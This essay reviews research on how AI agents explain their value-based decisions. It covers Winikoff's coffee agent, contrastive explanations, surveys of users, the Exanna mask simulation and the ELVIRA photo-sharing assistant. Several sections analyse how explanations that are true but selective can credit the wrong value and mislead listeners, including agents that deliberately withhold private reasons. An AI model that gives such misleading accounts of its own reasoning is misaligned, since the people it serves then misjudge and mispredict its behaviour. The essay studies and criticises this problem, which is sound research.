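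### Saying which attribute mattered

Jo would learn little from being told only that he preferred one set of annotations to another. Winikoff and colleagues therefore use another algorithm to turn the factors into English, taking the importance of the attributes into account. In one example, Jo starts close to the shop, which is now the nearest of the three options as well as the best and most expensive. Quality is the most important attribute. When asked why it paid at the shop, the agent replies that it had money, that the shop has "the best quality of coffee (and that is the most important attribute)", that it needed to pay to get the coffee, and that it wanted coffee from the shop.

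The shop also did best on distance, but the agent doesn't mention this. The omission is reasonable because quality ranks above distance and was enough on its own to put the shop first.

Sometimes less important attributes together outweigh the most important one. If the agent chooses the kitchen over the shop, it can say that it accepted poorer coffee "despite quality of coffee being my most important attribute", because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. This tells Jo which two attributes favoured the choice and which one opposed it, so it meets, at least in outline, Tzeng and Dignum's request that explanations include the trade-off.

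The explanation changes if quality and price are equally important and distance matters less. For the same trip to the nearby shop, the explanation is now that the shop "has better quality and distance" than the office and the kitchen. It omits price, although price now matters as much as quality and was the only attribute on which the shop was worse. Jo would learn why the shop was attractive, but not that the agent had weighed the shop's high price against those advantages.

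He also can't tell what distance contributed. Quality and price may have cancelled out, and the short walk decided the matter. Or the improvement in quality may have been large enough to justify the price, and the agent would have gone to the shop even if it had been far away. The sentence fits both cases, but they lead to different predictions about what the agent will do when Jo starts from the other side of the campus. Numerical shares of credit would help distinguish the two cases, but the algorithm doesn't calculate any.

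These sentences rely on the assumptions that the attributes are separate and that the agent knows their order of importance. Quality, cost and distance are separate enough, since the price of a coffee is a different fact from the length of the walk, but safety and health overlap.

Even with separate attributes, the number of levels the programmer gives each one can change both the choice and the attribute credited for it. Jo's top priority is real coffee over a coffee-like drink, and both the office and the shop provide real coffee. With only those two levels, they would tie on quality, and Jo's concern for money would favour the office. The annotations add a level by dividing real coffee into "good" and "very good", which lets the shop win on quality.

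### Asking "why this instead of that?"

The explanation function can collect more than a listener wants. Suppose that the agent gets coffee from the kitchen, using its own staff card. A colleague's card is also available and the agent has money, but Ann is out. The answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six factors:

- The agent wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
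- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred the kitchen's coffee to the shop's.

Someone who asks this question probably wants to know why the agent did not borrow a card. Winikoff makes that comparison explicit with a contrastive question, which asks why the agent did one thing instead of another. The rejected alternative is called the foil. If the foil is getting a colleague's card, the answer has only two factors: the agent had its own card, and it preferred that card to a colleague's.

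The function uses the foil to filter the full explanation. It removes the goal of getting coffee from the kitchen, because both cards would have served that goal, so it cannot explain the choice between them. For the same reason, it removes everything that explains why the agent was heading for the kitchen, including its preference for the kitchen's coffee over the shop's. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the listener would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising. It keeps the choice where the two actions diverge, because that is where the agent decided between them.

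How many factors the filter removes depends on where in the tree the foil branches off from what the agent did. If the question had been why the agent got its card instead of going to the shop, the two actions would split at the top of the tree, and applying Winikoff's definitions would remove none of the six factors. One of them is that Ann was out, which explains why the agent did not go to her office but has no bearing on the shop.

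The foil can also change which value deserves credit, as in the case of the care robot that warned its patient. If all three coffee options are available and Jo uses Ann's machine, he gets better coffee than in the kitchen and cheaper coffee than at the shop. The explanation should therefore cite quality to somebody who expected him to use the kitchen, and price to somebody who expected him to go to the shop.

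People often leave the foil unstated. Winikoff's function then considers every action the agent could have started instead at any of the choices leading to the action in question. It produces an answer for each of these foils and combines the answers, leaving out a factor only if none of them includes it. This is cautious, but it makes the explanation longer than it would need to be if the person had stated the foil.

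To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees. Each had at least 20 nodes, at most five levels and at most five branches per node, which made them similar to a published tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action in a tree and every valid foil, a program counted the factors in the full and contrastive explanations. Once full explanations had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same, so the saving grew with the length of the full explanation. Contrastive explanations were also considerably shorter than full ones in two trees that Winikoff had not generated, for lift control and logistics.

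A filter can only shorten a list, so only the size of this reduction was in doubt. The test also counted factors but did not measure whether they were the ones a listener would want. Any preferences in these explanations come from the same inference as before, so filtering cannot correct an inference that credits the agent with a preference it never had.

In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari answer the same kind of question for agents written in AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents. Given an event and a foil, their method reconstructs the decision from a log of what the agent did and the triggers and conditions of its plans.

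### What people made of the explanations

Three surveys have tested explanations of this kind on people. In the first, which Winikoff and colleagues summarise, 109 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk read about Jo and his coffee. They were divided at random into three groups, and each group learned that Jo had made a different choice. Every participant then ranked five explanations. If Jo had used Ann's machine, these were the choices:

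| Contents | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Valuing and belief | "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money." |
| General valuing | "This is the best possible coffee available." |
| Specific valuing | "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop." |
| Beliefs | "I've no money; Ann was in her room." |
| Goal and belief | "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room." |

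Participants preferred the explanation that combined a valuing with a belief and the one that gave a specific valuing. Winikoff and colleagues take this as evidence that valuings make explanations more effective, since both contain one. But the explanation that gave a general valuing came last in two of the three groups. In the table, it differs from one of the two favourites only in lacking "I had no money." Without those words, a reader who knows about the shop may wonder how Ann's pods could be the best coffee available. The general valuing did better in the group that learned Jo had gone to the shop, where it was plainly true. People probably liked a preference they could check against the alternatives, rather than any mention of a preference.

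Winikoff and Sidorenko used a different scenario for the second survey. Participants imagined having a smartphone assistant called SAM, which knows that its user gets home by walking, cycling or taking the bus. One day SAM buys a bus ticket without being asked. The user, who usually walks or cycles, is surprised and presses a "please explain" button. Participants again ranked five explanations, which were different combinations of four kinds of component.

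| Component | Content in the SAM scenario | Change in the odds of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing | The bus is the quickest way home, and SAM believes that speed matters most to the user. | +1002.3% |
| Belief | There was no bicycle, but there was money for the bus. | +127% |
| Desire | SAM wanted to let the user catch the bus. | +71.6% |
| Link | The user needed a ticket to take the bus. | −68.65% |

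These figures are changes in odds, not probability. An increase of 1002.3% multiplies the odds by about 11, so an explanation with even odds of being preferred would then have odds of about 11 to 1. Beliefs roughly doubled the odds, and the difference between beliefs and desires was not statistically significant. The most preferred explanation contained a valuing and beliefs, and the two explanations without a valuing ranked last.

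Part of the valuing's advantage may come from the scenario. Most people would ask why the user could not walk. The missing bicycle explains only why SAM did not suggest cycling, and SAM's goal of getting the user to catch the bus doesn't answer the question either. Only the valuing, that the bus is faster, does. If the weather had made walking impossible, a belief about the weather might have explained the advice equally well. Winikoff and Sidorenko acknowledge a similar problem with links. Only the longest explanation contained one, so participants may have disliked its length rather than the link.

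The survey also found that participants who trusted technology more in general tended to trust SAM more, with a moderate correlation of 0.46 among 74 participants. Winikoff and Sidorenko find this encouraging, because it means explanations could still affect trust in a particular system. But participants gave their opinion of SAM after reading all five explanations, so the survey cannot show which of them, if any, led participants to trust it.

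The third survey gave different people different explanations, which allows a fairer comparison. Winikoff recruited participants on the research platform Prolific and randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Each read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing 30 from people who failed at least one attention check and 27 from people whose answers to different questions about trust were inconsistent. Those 27 were about a fifth of the responses from people who passed the attention checks, which is a large share to exclude based on answers about trust, the very thing the survey was measuring.

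People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full ones. On a five-point scale, their median trust was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 for full explanations. The paper is inconsistent about which of the two lower figures belongs to which system. Contrastive explanations also gave people more confidence that the system had done what it should, but only in two of the six scenarios. Ratings of the explanations' quality did not differ significantly.

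Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation, and in two scenarios people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suggests that explanations may reduce trust if they are too long or complicated, and mentions an earlier study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations.

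People trusted the contrastive explanations more but did not always prefer them. When all participants compared the two kinds side by side, they favoured the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they favoured the full version, the robot turned a pancake with a spatula. The foil was tossing the pancake in the air, so the contrastive explanation was only that the robot had a spatula. The filter had removed the fact that the first side was ready, which anyone wondering why the robot was turning the pancake at that moment needed to know.

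We can't learn much about valuings from this, because the explanations in the third survey contained only beliefs and goals. For example, the robot took the ingredients from the cupboard because they were all at home, and mixed them by hand because it had no mixer. A longer explanation that also gave the relevant preference might have done better or worse.

Tzeng and Dignum claim, partly on the basis of this research, that value-based explanations justify decisions more effectively, but the research gives that claim little direct support. In the SAM survey, participants rated whether each explanation was "acceptable", defined as being a valid explanation of the software's behaviour. Somebody could find the explanation valid and still object to SAM spending money on a bus ticket. The third survey came closer by asking whether the system had done what it should, but it didn't test valuings.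 Nobody has yet asked that question about explanations that differ only in whether they include a valuing.

The surveys also did not test whether people notice when an explanation credits the wrong value. In the SAM survey, every valuing cited speed, so participants never compared a true account of SAM's priorities with a false one. They could not see the program's preferences, and they might have ranked a false statement that SAM bought the ticket for the user's comfort just as high.

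The third survey may contain an accidental example of a similar error. In two scenarios, the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies to a first responder, but the full explanations in the paper's appendix give its task as guiding the responder. This could be a loose description of the task or a mistake in turning the program's output into English. The contrastive versions omit the task, yet people who read the full versions did not rate them significantly lower in quality. This is weak evidence that readers overlook a wrong goal, because each group had only about 35 people and the explanations also differed in length. A proper test would describe two agents that make the same choice because of different values, give some participants the true value and others the false one, and ask them to predict what each agent will do next.

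## Fitting the explanation to the listener's values

A full list of an agent's reasons can be too long to be useful, and some of the reasons may be private. Winikoff shortens the list by considering which alternative the listener had in mind, while Tzeng and colleagues consider what the listener cares about. They introduce Exanna, the framework behind their mask simulation, with a story about two colleagues. Alice comes to the office in a mask and sees that Bella isn't wearing one. Bella goes without a mask both because the office is free of infection risk and because masks give her eczema. Since both women care about health, Bella tells Alice only that the office is safe, and Alice accepts that.

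Bella's answer is true, brief and discreet. It may also credit the wrong reason, depending on what the eczema contributed to her decision. If the agent is a program, that contribution depends on how the program makes decisions.

### From payoffs to rules

An Exanna agent scores each action using the weighted sum of payoffs described earlier. The simulation has two values, freedom and health. Freedom means following one's own preferences, so for an agent that dislikes masks, it gives 1 for going without and −1 for wearing one. When the infection risk is high, health gives 1 for wearing a mask and −1 for going without. When there is no risk, it gives 0. Payoffs also depend on the place. A hospital gives 0.5 for a mask and −0.5 for none, an office gives half as much, and homes, parties and parks favour going without. Approval or disapproval from other agents also counts towards the score.

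The agent learns if-then rules from these payoffs using a method called XCS. A genetic algorithm produces new rules by recombining old ones and randomly adding or removing conditions, while reinforcement learning tracks the reward each rule brings. Every rule has a predicted reward, a number of copies, and a fitness based on the accuracy of its past predictions. If a general rule predicts rewards with less error than a more specific one, XCS keeps the general rule and discards the other.

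Several rules usually apply at once, and they can disagree. For each action, the agent multiplies the fitness, number of copies and predicted reward of every rule that recommends it, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Tzeng and colleagues illustrate this with four rules for Bella:

| Condition | Fitness of the rule "wear a mask" | Fitness of the rule "go without" |
|---|---|---|
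| The infection risk is low | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The other person values health | 0.8 | 0.2 |

They conclude that Bella goes without a mask. On fitness alone, however, wearing one would score higher, at 1.1 to 0.9, so the copies or predicted rewards must account for her choice. The paper gives no figures for either.

The agent builds the explanation, which the paper calls a rationale, by collecting the conditions of all the rules that recommended the chosen action. Applied literally, this method would list Alice's concern for health among Bella's reasons for not wearing a mask, although the rules with that condition favoured a mask by four to one. An explanation can therefore give a factor the wrong credit even before the agent withholds anything.

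### What the agent withholds and what the listener checks

Some conditions are public, such as the place, and others are private, such as the agent's belief about infection risk or its dislike of masks. The agent removes a private condition from the rationale unless it relates to the agent's own values or the listener's. The designer decides which conditions relate to which values, linking risk to health and preferences to freedom. Two health-minded agents tell each other about risk but not preferences, and two freedom-loving agents do the reverse. When a health-minded agent meets a freedom-loving one, the rationale includes both.

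The program leaves out Bella's eczema because it treats her dislike of masks as a preference. But if the designer had linked eczema, a health matter, to health, the filter would have disclosed it to Alice, because she and Bella share that value. Bella's privacy therefore depends on how the designer labeled her reason, since the program doesn't estimate how sensitive the information is. Tzeng and colleagues say that future versions should model the harm of losing privacy.

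The listener adds the private information in the rationale to her own beliefs and works out which actions her own rules support. She accepts the rationale if at least one applicable rule supports the action she saw. For example, once Alice believes there is no risk, she may find that one of her own rules also supports going without a mask.

This check shows whether Alice could have acted the same way on the facts Bella gave her, but not whether those facts motivated Bella. The assistant with the taxi contract could pass it by mentioning the ice to anyone who would take a taxi on an icy day.

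### The mask simulation

The simulated society has 200 agents, who move between five homes, five offices, five parties, a park and a hospital. At each step, an agent goes to one place and has a 50% chance of interacting with another agent there. Half of the agents value only health and half value only freedom. Tzeng and colleagues compared three societies, running each simulation 10 times for 30,000 steps. Agents in the Share-All society disclose everything they know about their situation. Those in the Share-Rules society disclose the rules behind their choice, and those in the Exanna society disclose their rules after filtering them. These are the average results:

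| Measure | Share-All | Share-Rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of rationales accepted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Social experience (total payoff, from −3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Proportion of private information withheld | 0.00 | about 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Departure from the agent's own goal | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Filtering raised the acceptance rate for rationales by two percentage points. The paper calls this a large effect, but it reports the same effect sizes for acceptance as for social experience, 1.80 against Share-All and 3.11 against Share-Rules. An effect size here is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. The acceptance means differ by 0.02 and the standard deviation in the Share-All society is also 0.02, so the effect size should be about 1, not 1.80. The reported figures fit social experience better, and someone may have copied them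 into the wrong row, so the means are a safer guide.

The privacy result follows almost directly from the filter. If the agents mix evenly, about half of meetings are between agents with the same value. In those meetings, the filter removes one of the two private conditions, risk or preference, so agents withhold about a quarter of their private information overall.

Social experience also improved, but this seems to be partly because some agents changed what they did, rather than because they justified the same behaviour better. Exanna agents received more disapproval than the others at first, and then some of the freedom-loving ones began to act against their own goals. Their average payoff from their own actions was slightly lower than in the other societies (0.94 compared with 0.96), while feedback improved for both types of agent.

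The norms that emerged fit poorly with the story about Bella. Tzeng and colleagues count a rule as a norm when more than 90% of agents adopt it. In all three societies, one norm that emerged was for an agent who dislikes masks to wear one when meeting a health-minded colleague in an office with no infection risk, which is Bella's situation.

The simulation also leaves out most of the difficulties of explaining decisions to people. All the listeners were software, and every agent could see which value the other one held. Winikoff and Sidorenko found survey evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short, so people may want more than a filtered rationale gives them. In the main runs, each agent gave one value a weight of 1 and the other 0, so no agent had to balance freedom against health.

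Tzeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, in five runs instead of ten. Agents accepted 60.79% of rationales in the Share-All society, 59.50% in Share-Rules and 63.23% in Exanna, but the difference between Exanna and Share-All was not statistically significant. Social experience was again best in Exanna, at 0.65 compared with 0.53 and 0.52 in the other two. The proportion of private information withheld stayed at 0.25. The filter apparently used only each agent's main value, because every agent now cared about both values to some extent, and a filter that used both would have withheld nothing.

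### Privacy or misattribution?

There is a good case for Bella's silence. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) applies the theory of contextual integrity to assistants that hold several people's profiles. Under this theory, privacy means that information flows appropriately within its context. Bella's doctor should hear about her eczema, but sharing an office does not entitle Alice to Bella's medical history. Alice is concerned about infection, and the absence of risk fully answers that concern. Bella's reason for disliking masks doesn't affect Alice's safety. People also don't normally owe each other every reason for what they do, and Bella has said nothing false.

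The objection to Bella's answer is that a safe office removes a reason to wear a mask but doesn't give her a reason to go without one. In the simulation, health is neutral when there is no risk, and the payoff for being in the office favours masks. An agent therefore needs some other reason to leave its mask off, and Bella's is her eczema. If Alice takes "it's safe here" as the explanation, she will expect Bella to put on a mask as soon as infections rise, or whenever a nervous visitor asks her to. Bella may refuse in both cases, and Alice will then feel misled even though what Bella told her was true.

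The same answer can be harmless or misleading depending on what Alice does with it, so I would consider how she uses it as well as its content.

If the listener only wants to know whether she can sit next to Bella today, the eczema is irrelevant, and leaving it out to protect privacy is legitimate. But if she is deciding whether to send Bella to a hospital ward next week, she needs to know that Bella may not be able to wear a mask, and leaving out the eczema leads her to credit the wrong reason.

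Bella could avoid most of the problem by saying, "It's safe here, and I have a personal reason too." Alice would then know the explanation was incomplete, but she wouldn't learn about the eczema. An Exanna agent could add a similar sentence, because it already counts the private conditions it discloses when it calculates its privacy score. But the hint invites questions, and colleagues may guess the reason.

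Omission becomes harder to defend when an agent weighs two values against each other. Take a freedom-loving agent from the additional runs, with weights of 0.7 for freedom and 0.3 for health, that dislikes masks and is in a hospital. Suppose that the payoff for the place is simply added to the weighted payoffs and that nobody gives feedback. The totals are then:

| Action | No infection risk | High infection risk |
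|---|---|---|
| Go without a mask | 0.7 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Wear a mask | −0.7 + 0 + 0.5 = −0.2 | −0.7 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.1 |

The agent goes without a mask when the hospital is safe and wears one when it isn't. But if it explains itself to another freedom-loving agent, a filter that considers only their main value removes the infection risk from the explanation and leaves the dislike of masks. The explanation then credits freedom alone for a choice that also depended on the hospital being safe, so the listener would wrongly expect the agent to go without a mask in a risky hospital too.

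### Explaining a shared photograph

An agent that serves several people may have to explain one decision to listeners with different values. Mosca and Such (2021), in *ELVIRA*, designed an agent for friends who appear in the same photograph and disagree about who should see it online. It combines two considerations: each person's utility, which is what they gain or lose from a particular audience, and four broad directions from Schwartz's circle. Mosca and Such translate the directions into behaviour:

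| Direction | Meaning in a dispute about a photograph |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Everyone compromises the same |
| Conservation | Everyone's privacy is preserved |
| Self-transcendence | Other people are happy |
| Self-enhancement | The user gets their own way |

Each user ranks the four directions. To score an audience for a user, the agent adds 4 points if the audience promotes the user's top direction and subtracts 4 if it demotes that direction. It uses 3, 2 and 1 points for the second, third and fourth directions. The agent multiplies the result by the user's utility, then adds up the scores of everyone in the picture. It chooses the audience with the highest total, provided that the choice passes a few critical questions adapted from Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme.

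In one example, Kay wants to share a photograph with people up to three links away in the network. Dan and Zoe prefer a limit of two links, and Zoe also wants to share it only with closer relationships. ELVIRA recommends Zoe's choice to all three as the best compromise, but explains it differently to each woman. It tells Kay, who puts other people's happiness first, that her own choice would not make the others happy or preserve everyone's privacy. It tells Zoe, who puts getting her own way first, that the recommendation gives her what she wants and preserves everyone's privacy.

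Both explanations can be true, because they describe what the decision does for each person's values, but neither shows what produced it. The winning total also includes Dan's score and everyone's utility, and Zoe's wish to get her way may have contributed little. If she concludes that the agent tends to favour her, its decision about the next photograph may surprise her. Kay and Zoe also both receive the general statement that the audience is the best compromise, which is closer to the actual cause.

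Even that statement depends on how the score is calculated. In the 2021 formula, an audience that gives a user negative utility and demotes their values gets a positive score, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The agent could then recommend an audience partly because it was bad for a user in both respects. The journal version, *An explainable assistant for multiuser privacy* (2022), corrects this by making the score negative when both numbers are negative.

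Unlike Exanna, ELVIRA was tested on people. Mosca and Such analysed the answers of 233 people, who each imagined being in six photographs and disagreeing with two simulated friends. Sixty of them, chosen at random, received ELVIRA's recommendations and explanations. The others received recommendations from one of three systems, which considered only utility, considered only values, or followed the uploader's wishes, as Facebook does. People were more willing to accept ELVIRA's recommendations than those based on utility or the uploader's wishes, but not significantly more willing than those based on values alone. They were most satisfied with ELVIRA's output, the only one with a positive average rating on every question.

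The satisfaction result is hard to interpret because the systems based on utility and values only announced the conflict and a recommendation, so people may have liked having any explanation at all. The journal version tested this more directly with 64 participants, who compared a bare recommendation with two explanations of it. One explanation described the benefits of the recommended audience, and the other contrasted that audience with the participant's own choice. Participants rated both well above the bare recommendation, with no significant difference between them overall. But the study still did not compare a correct explanation with an incorrect one.

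A larger study in the same version, with 335 participants, also asked people why they would accept or reject a recommendation. They most often mentioned the content of the photograph and what might happen if it were posted, such as trouble between a bride and groom. ELVIRA's explanations covered the users' preferences and values but not the content of the photograph, so they could describe the agent accurately and still leave out what its users cared about most. Every participant's friends were simulated, so participants could not compare explanations with a real friend, as Kay might with Zoe.

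Later work has examined related questions. *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (2025) studied how 40 people chose privacy settings for group pictures in a game with three software players, but it did not test explanations. Other researchers have studied assistants built on language models, which may know far more about their users than an Exanna agent does. *MuPPET* (2026) tests whether such an assistant, given background knowledge about a user, reveals private facts in a group conversation. *IDP-Bench* (2026) examines whether language models protect information about people other than the user.

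Withholding a reason once may not be enough, because listeners ask further questions. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), Claude 3.5 Haiku's privacy score fell from 0.97 in the first round of a conversation to 0.82 by the fifth. An assistant that first told Alice the office was safe might mention the eczema a few questions later. It would then fail a privacy test, but it would get full marks for keeping the eczema secret, even if it let Alice go on believing that Bella would wear a mask if the risk returned.

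## How interdependent values lead to the wrong value being credited

Bella misled Alice by leaving something out. An explanation can also credit the wrong value when nobody withholds anything, because some values are interdependent, meaning their effects on a decision cannot be cleanly separated. Tzeng and Dignum say in general terms that interdependence causes misattribution, but the form of the error depends on how the values are connected. We can illustrate most of these forms by varying how the home-care assistant decides to book the taxi.

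### Two values that are each enough

Suppose the assistant compares the taxi with the walk by adding up points. The taxi gets 5 points for safety because the pavement is icy, and 5 for health because cold air is bad for the woman's lungs. It loses 4 for the fare. The total is 6, so the assistant books the taxi. Removing the points for just one of these values, safety or health, would leave a total of 1, and the assistant would still book the taxi. The decision is overdetermined, which means that either value would have been enough by itself.

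"For your safety" names a value that did count, but the woman will probably take it to mean that she could have walked if the pavement had been clear, which is false. A common test for causes is to remove one candidate and check whether the result changes. Here, the assistant would still have booked the taxi if either safety or health were removed, so the test wrongly implies that neither value mattered. An accurate answer would be "for your safety and your health, and either would have been enough."

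Keeling gives a moral example in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*. You promised Grandma that you would give money to the homeless if you had plenty, and you now pass a homeless person in need. Keeping the promise and being kind are each a sufficient reason to give. Keeling is discussing what you ought to do. Davidson distinguishes having a reason from acting on it, so which reason moved you is a separate question. If you had forgotten the promise when you gave, you acted out of kindness alone.

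The order in which a program considers values can matter too. Suppose the assistant checks safety first and stops once it finds a sufficient reason, so on icy mornings it never checks health. "For your safety" then correctly states what caused the booking. But if the council grits the pavement, the assistant will check health next and book the taxi anyway. Unless the assistant mentions this second check, its true explanation can lead the woman to predict wrongly that it won't book a taxi when the pavement is gritted.

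### When one value serves another

Safety may instead be a means to health. The assistant might care about health for its own sake and try to prevent falls only because they break bones. The explanation "for your safety" then mentions only the means. We could test for this if she started wearing padded hip protectors, which make a fall less harmful but no less likely. An assistant that cares about falls only because they break bones would book fewer taxis, while one that treats falls as bad in themselves would book as many as before.

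The chain can also run the other way. Suppose the woman has an ear infection that affects her balance, and the assistant considers her illness only because it makes her more likely to fall. If it tells her the taxi is for her health, she will expect taxis until the infection clears. But when a neighbour offers her an arm to hold, the assistant lets her walk, even though she is just as ill.

Philosophers distinguish ultimate reasons from derivative ones, which hold because of more basic reasons. Keeling notes that some who think reasons add up apply this only to ultimate reasons. Designers have a practical motive to do the same. If the assistant gives the taxi 5 points for preventing a fall and 5 more for preventing the broken hip that makes the fall bad, it counts one benefit twice. This overrates the taxi, and an explanation that divides the credit between safety and health presents one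 reason as two.

A value can even appear to compete with the value it serves. Tzeng and Dignum describe a parent who could cycle with the children to school and then on to work. Cycling would be best for the environment, but the parent might arrive late for a meeting. Being late could weaken the parent's motivation to support an environmental policy at the company, and that policy would help the environment far more than one car journey would harm it. If the parent drives for that reason, a colleague might conclude that the parent put punctuality ahead of the environment, when the parent wanted to be punctual for the environment's sake.

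### One piece of evidence for two values

Many programs can't observe ice or lungs and have to rely on something easier to measure. Suppose the assistant has only a thermometer. When the temperature is below zero, it adds points under safety, because pavements may be icy, and under health, because of the cold air. Let x be 1 on a freezing day and 0 otherwise, and let the weights of the two values be v₁ and v₂. Their joint contribution to the taxi's score is:

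v₁x + v₂x = (v₁ + v₂)x

Only the sum of the weights affects the choice. Weights of 0.4 for safety and 0.2 for health produce the same bookings as weights of 0.1 and 0.5. The assistant's settings contain two separate numbers, so it could report that it booked the taxi "mainly for your safety", even though how the total is split between safety and health doesn't affect anything it does.

If the woman believes the report, she will expect a taxi on a mild day when wet leaves cover the pavement, and she won't get one. "Because it was below zero" would better help her predict the assistant's behaviour, but it wouldn't explain why she should accept the fare.

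CAVA, the argumentation design with the garden sprinkler, allows one feature to influence two values. In the taxi case, the same thermometer reading could therefore yield one argument from safety and another from health. Both could be good justifications, but nothing in the decision would identify either as the explanation.

Osman and d'Inverno call behaviour aligned with a value if its outcome respects or promotes that value, and they also apply the term to the process that selected the behaviour. By this standard, the assistant with the thermometer is aligned with both safety and health on an icy morning, but that doesn't show that it booked the taxi for the sake of either.

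If the designer added the temperature rule after another client slipped on ice, then "we built this rule to keep you safe" is true, but it explains only the designer's decision. The woman still cannot use it to predict what the assistant will do about wet leaves. A sensor that detects ice would help more, because the program could then respond to the danger of falling and to the cold separately.

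### Values that count only in combination

The assistant may multiply values instead of adding them. Suppose it rates the chance of a fall under safety and the damage a fall would do under health. It books a taxi if the product of the two ratings is greater than 5, which represents the fare.

| Pavement | Fragile bones (damage 3) | Strong bones (damage 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Icy (chance of a fall 3) | 9, so it books a taxi | 3, so she walks |
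| Gritted (chance of a fall 1) | 3, so she walks | 1, so she walks |

Ice raises the score by 6 for a woman with fragile bones but by only 2 for a woman with strong ones, so safety doesn't contribute a fixed amount. Explaining the taxi as "for your safety" wrongly suggests that anybody would have got one on that ice, while "for your health" wrongly suggests that a woman with fragile bones would get one on a gritted pavement too. The assistant needs to mention the ice and the fragile bones together.

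A value can also depend on a condition that is neither a value nor a reason. Suppose the assistant respects the woman's choice to walk only if she knows about the ice. One morning she sees the ice from her window and decides to walk anyway, so the assistant doesn't send a taxi. It can truthfully explain, "I respected your choice." On the next icy morning she says she will walk before she has opened the curtains, and the assistant sends a taxi. Knowing about the ice was never a reason to walk, but the assistant gave her choice no weight without it.

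The same consideration sometimes counts for an option and sometimes against it, depending on the other considerations present. Keeling quotes an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but the two together are a weaker reason because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Rain therefore counts against running on a cool day and in favour of it on a hot one. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives a moral example from Kant, who held that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious.

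### Kagan and Dancy on what a comparison can show

To find out what safety contributes, a tester might compare two mornings that differ only in whether the pavement is icy. Philosophers use the same method to find out what matters morally. Brown recounts James Rachels's example of two men who each set out to drown an innocent cousin. One man drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels judges the two equally bad and infers that the difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in euthanasia either.

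Kagan (1988) rejects this kind of inference in *The additive fallacy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan thinks it relies on the assumption that each factor has its own positive or negative effect and that an act's moral status is the sum of these effects. If that were so, a factor would make the same difference in every pair of cases.

Kagan has two main objections. First, someone could describe another pair of cases that also differ only in killing versus letting die, but in which killing seems far worse. If one pair could settle the matter, Rachels's pair would prove that killing is no worse than letting die, and the other would prove the opposite. Second, Kagan asks why the factors should be added together rather than multiplied or combined in some other way.

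The multiplying assistant illustrates this. A tester who works with a strong-boned client finds that the client walks whether or not there is ice, and might report that the assistant ignores safety. A second tester, whose client has fragile bones, finds that whether the client walks depends entirely on the ice. Both comparisons are accurate, but it would be a mistake to apply either result to other clients.

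Kagan's objections are about how considerations combine into a verdict. Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons is a more radical claim about the considerations themselves. Tsu's *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness* explains that, on this view, a feature that is a reason for an action in one context may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. The fact that a statement is a lie normally counts against making it, but in a bluffing game it may count in favour. Dancy calls the fact that this is a game an "enabler", meaning that it allows another feature to work as a reason without being part of that reason. The woman's knowledge of the ice played the same role in the assistant's respect for her choice.

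A feature may also be bad without making the result worse. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses Derek Parfit's view of a world that gains extra people whose lives are worth living but worse than everyone else's, while nobody already there loses anything. Parfit calls the resulting inequality a bad feature but denies that it makes the outcome worse. A program could similarly record a loss of privacy or thrift but ignore it when choosing, so a log of the loss would not show that it affected the choice.

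### The defence of stable contributions

One reply is that Dancy and his allies have chosen the wrong considerations. *Ethics without reasons?*, a discussion of Dancy's 2004 book, objects that the reasons in his examples are not ultimate. It also offers an apparent exception to holism, since causing suffering to a non-rational being always seems to count against an action. The same reply works for Horty's runner. If discomfort is what really matters, then heat and rain switch between counting for and against running only because they affect discomfort differently on different days, and discomfort itself always counts against running.

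It also works for the assistant that multiplies. Multiplying the chance of a fall by the damage it would do gives a single quantity, the expected injury, which the assistant can compare with the fare in the usual way. On this view, the ratings for safety and health did not contribute separately, and the value behind the decision was avoiding injury. But "for your safety" is no more accurate an explanation than before, because it still leaves out the fragile bones.

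Keeling doubts that appealing to ultimate reasons can save addition in ethics. In one example, a witness has to say whether she saw the defendant plotting against the state. She ought to confirm it only if it is true and the state is legitimate, so that her testimony is both honest and just. Neither honesty nor justice is enough alone to justify confirming it, and at least one defender of ultimate reasons counts both among them.

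Keeling then shows that a simple adding rule cannot handle both this case and the promise to Grandma. The rule scores each factor 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, multiplies each score by the factor's weight, and adds the results. If two factors have equal weights and only one is present, the total is zero. If the rule approves actions that total zero, either factor is enough, as in Grandma's case; if it rejects them, both are needed, as in the witness's case. Keeling proves that changing the weights does not help, and rejects several other repairs, such as adding a constant to the sum.

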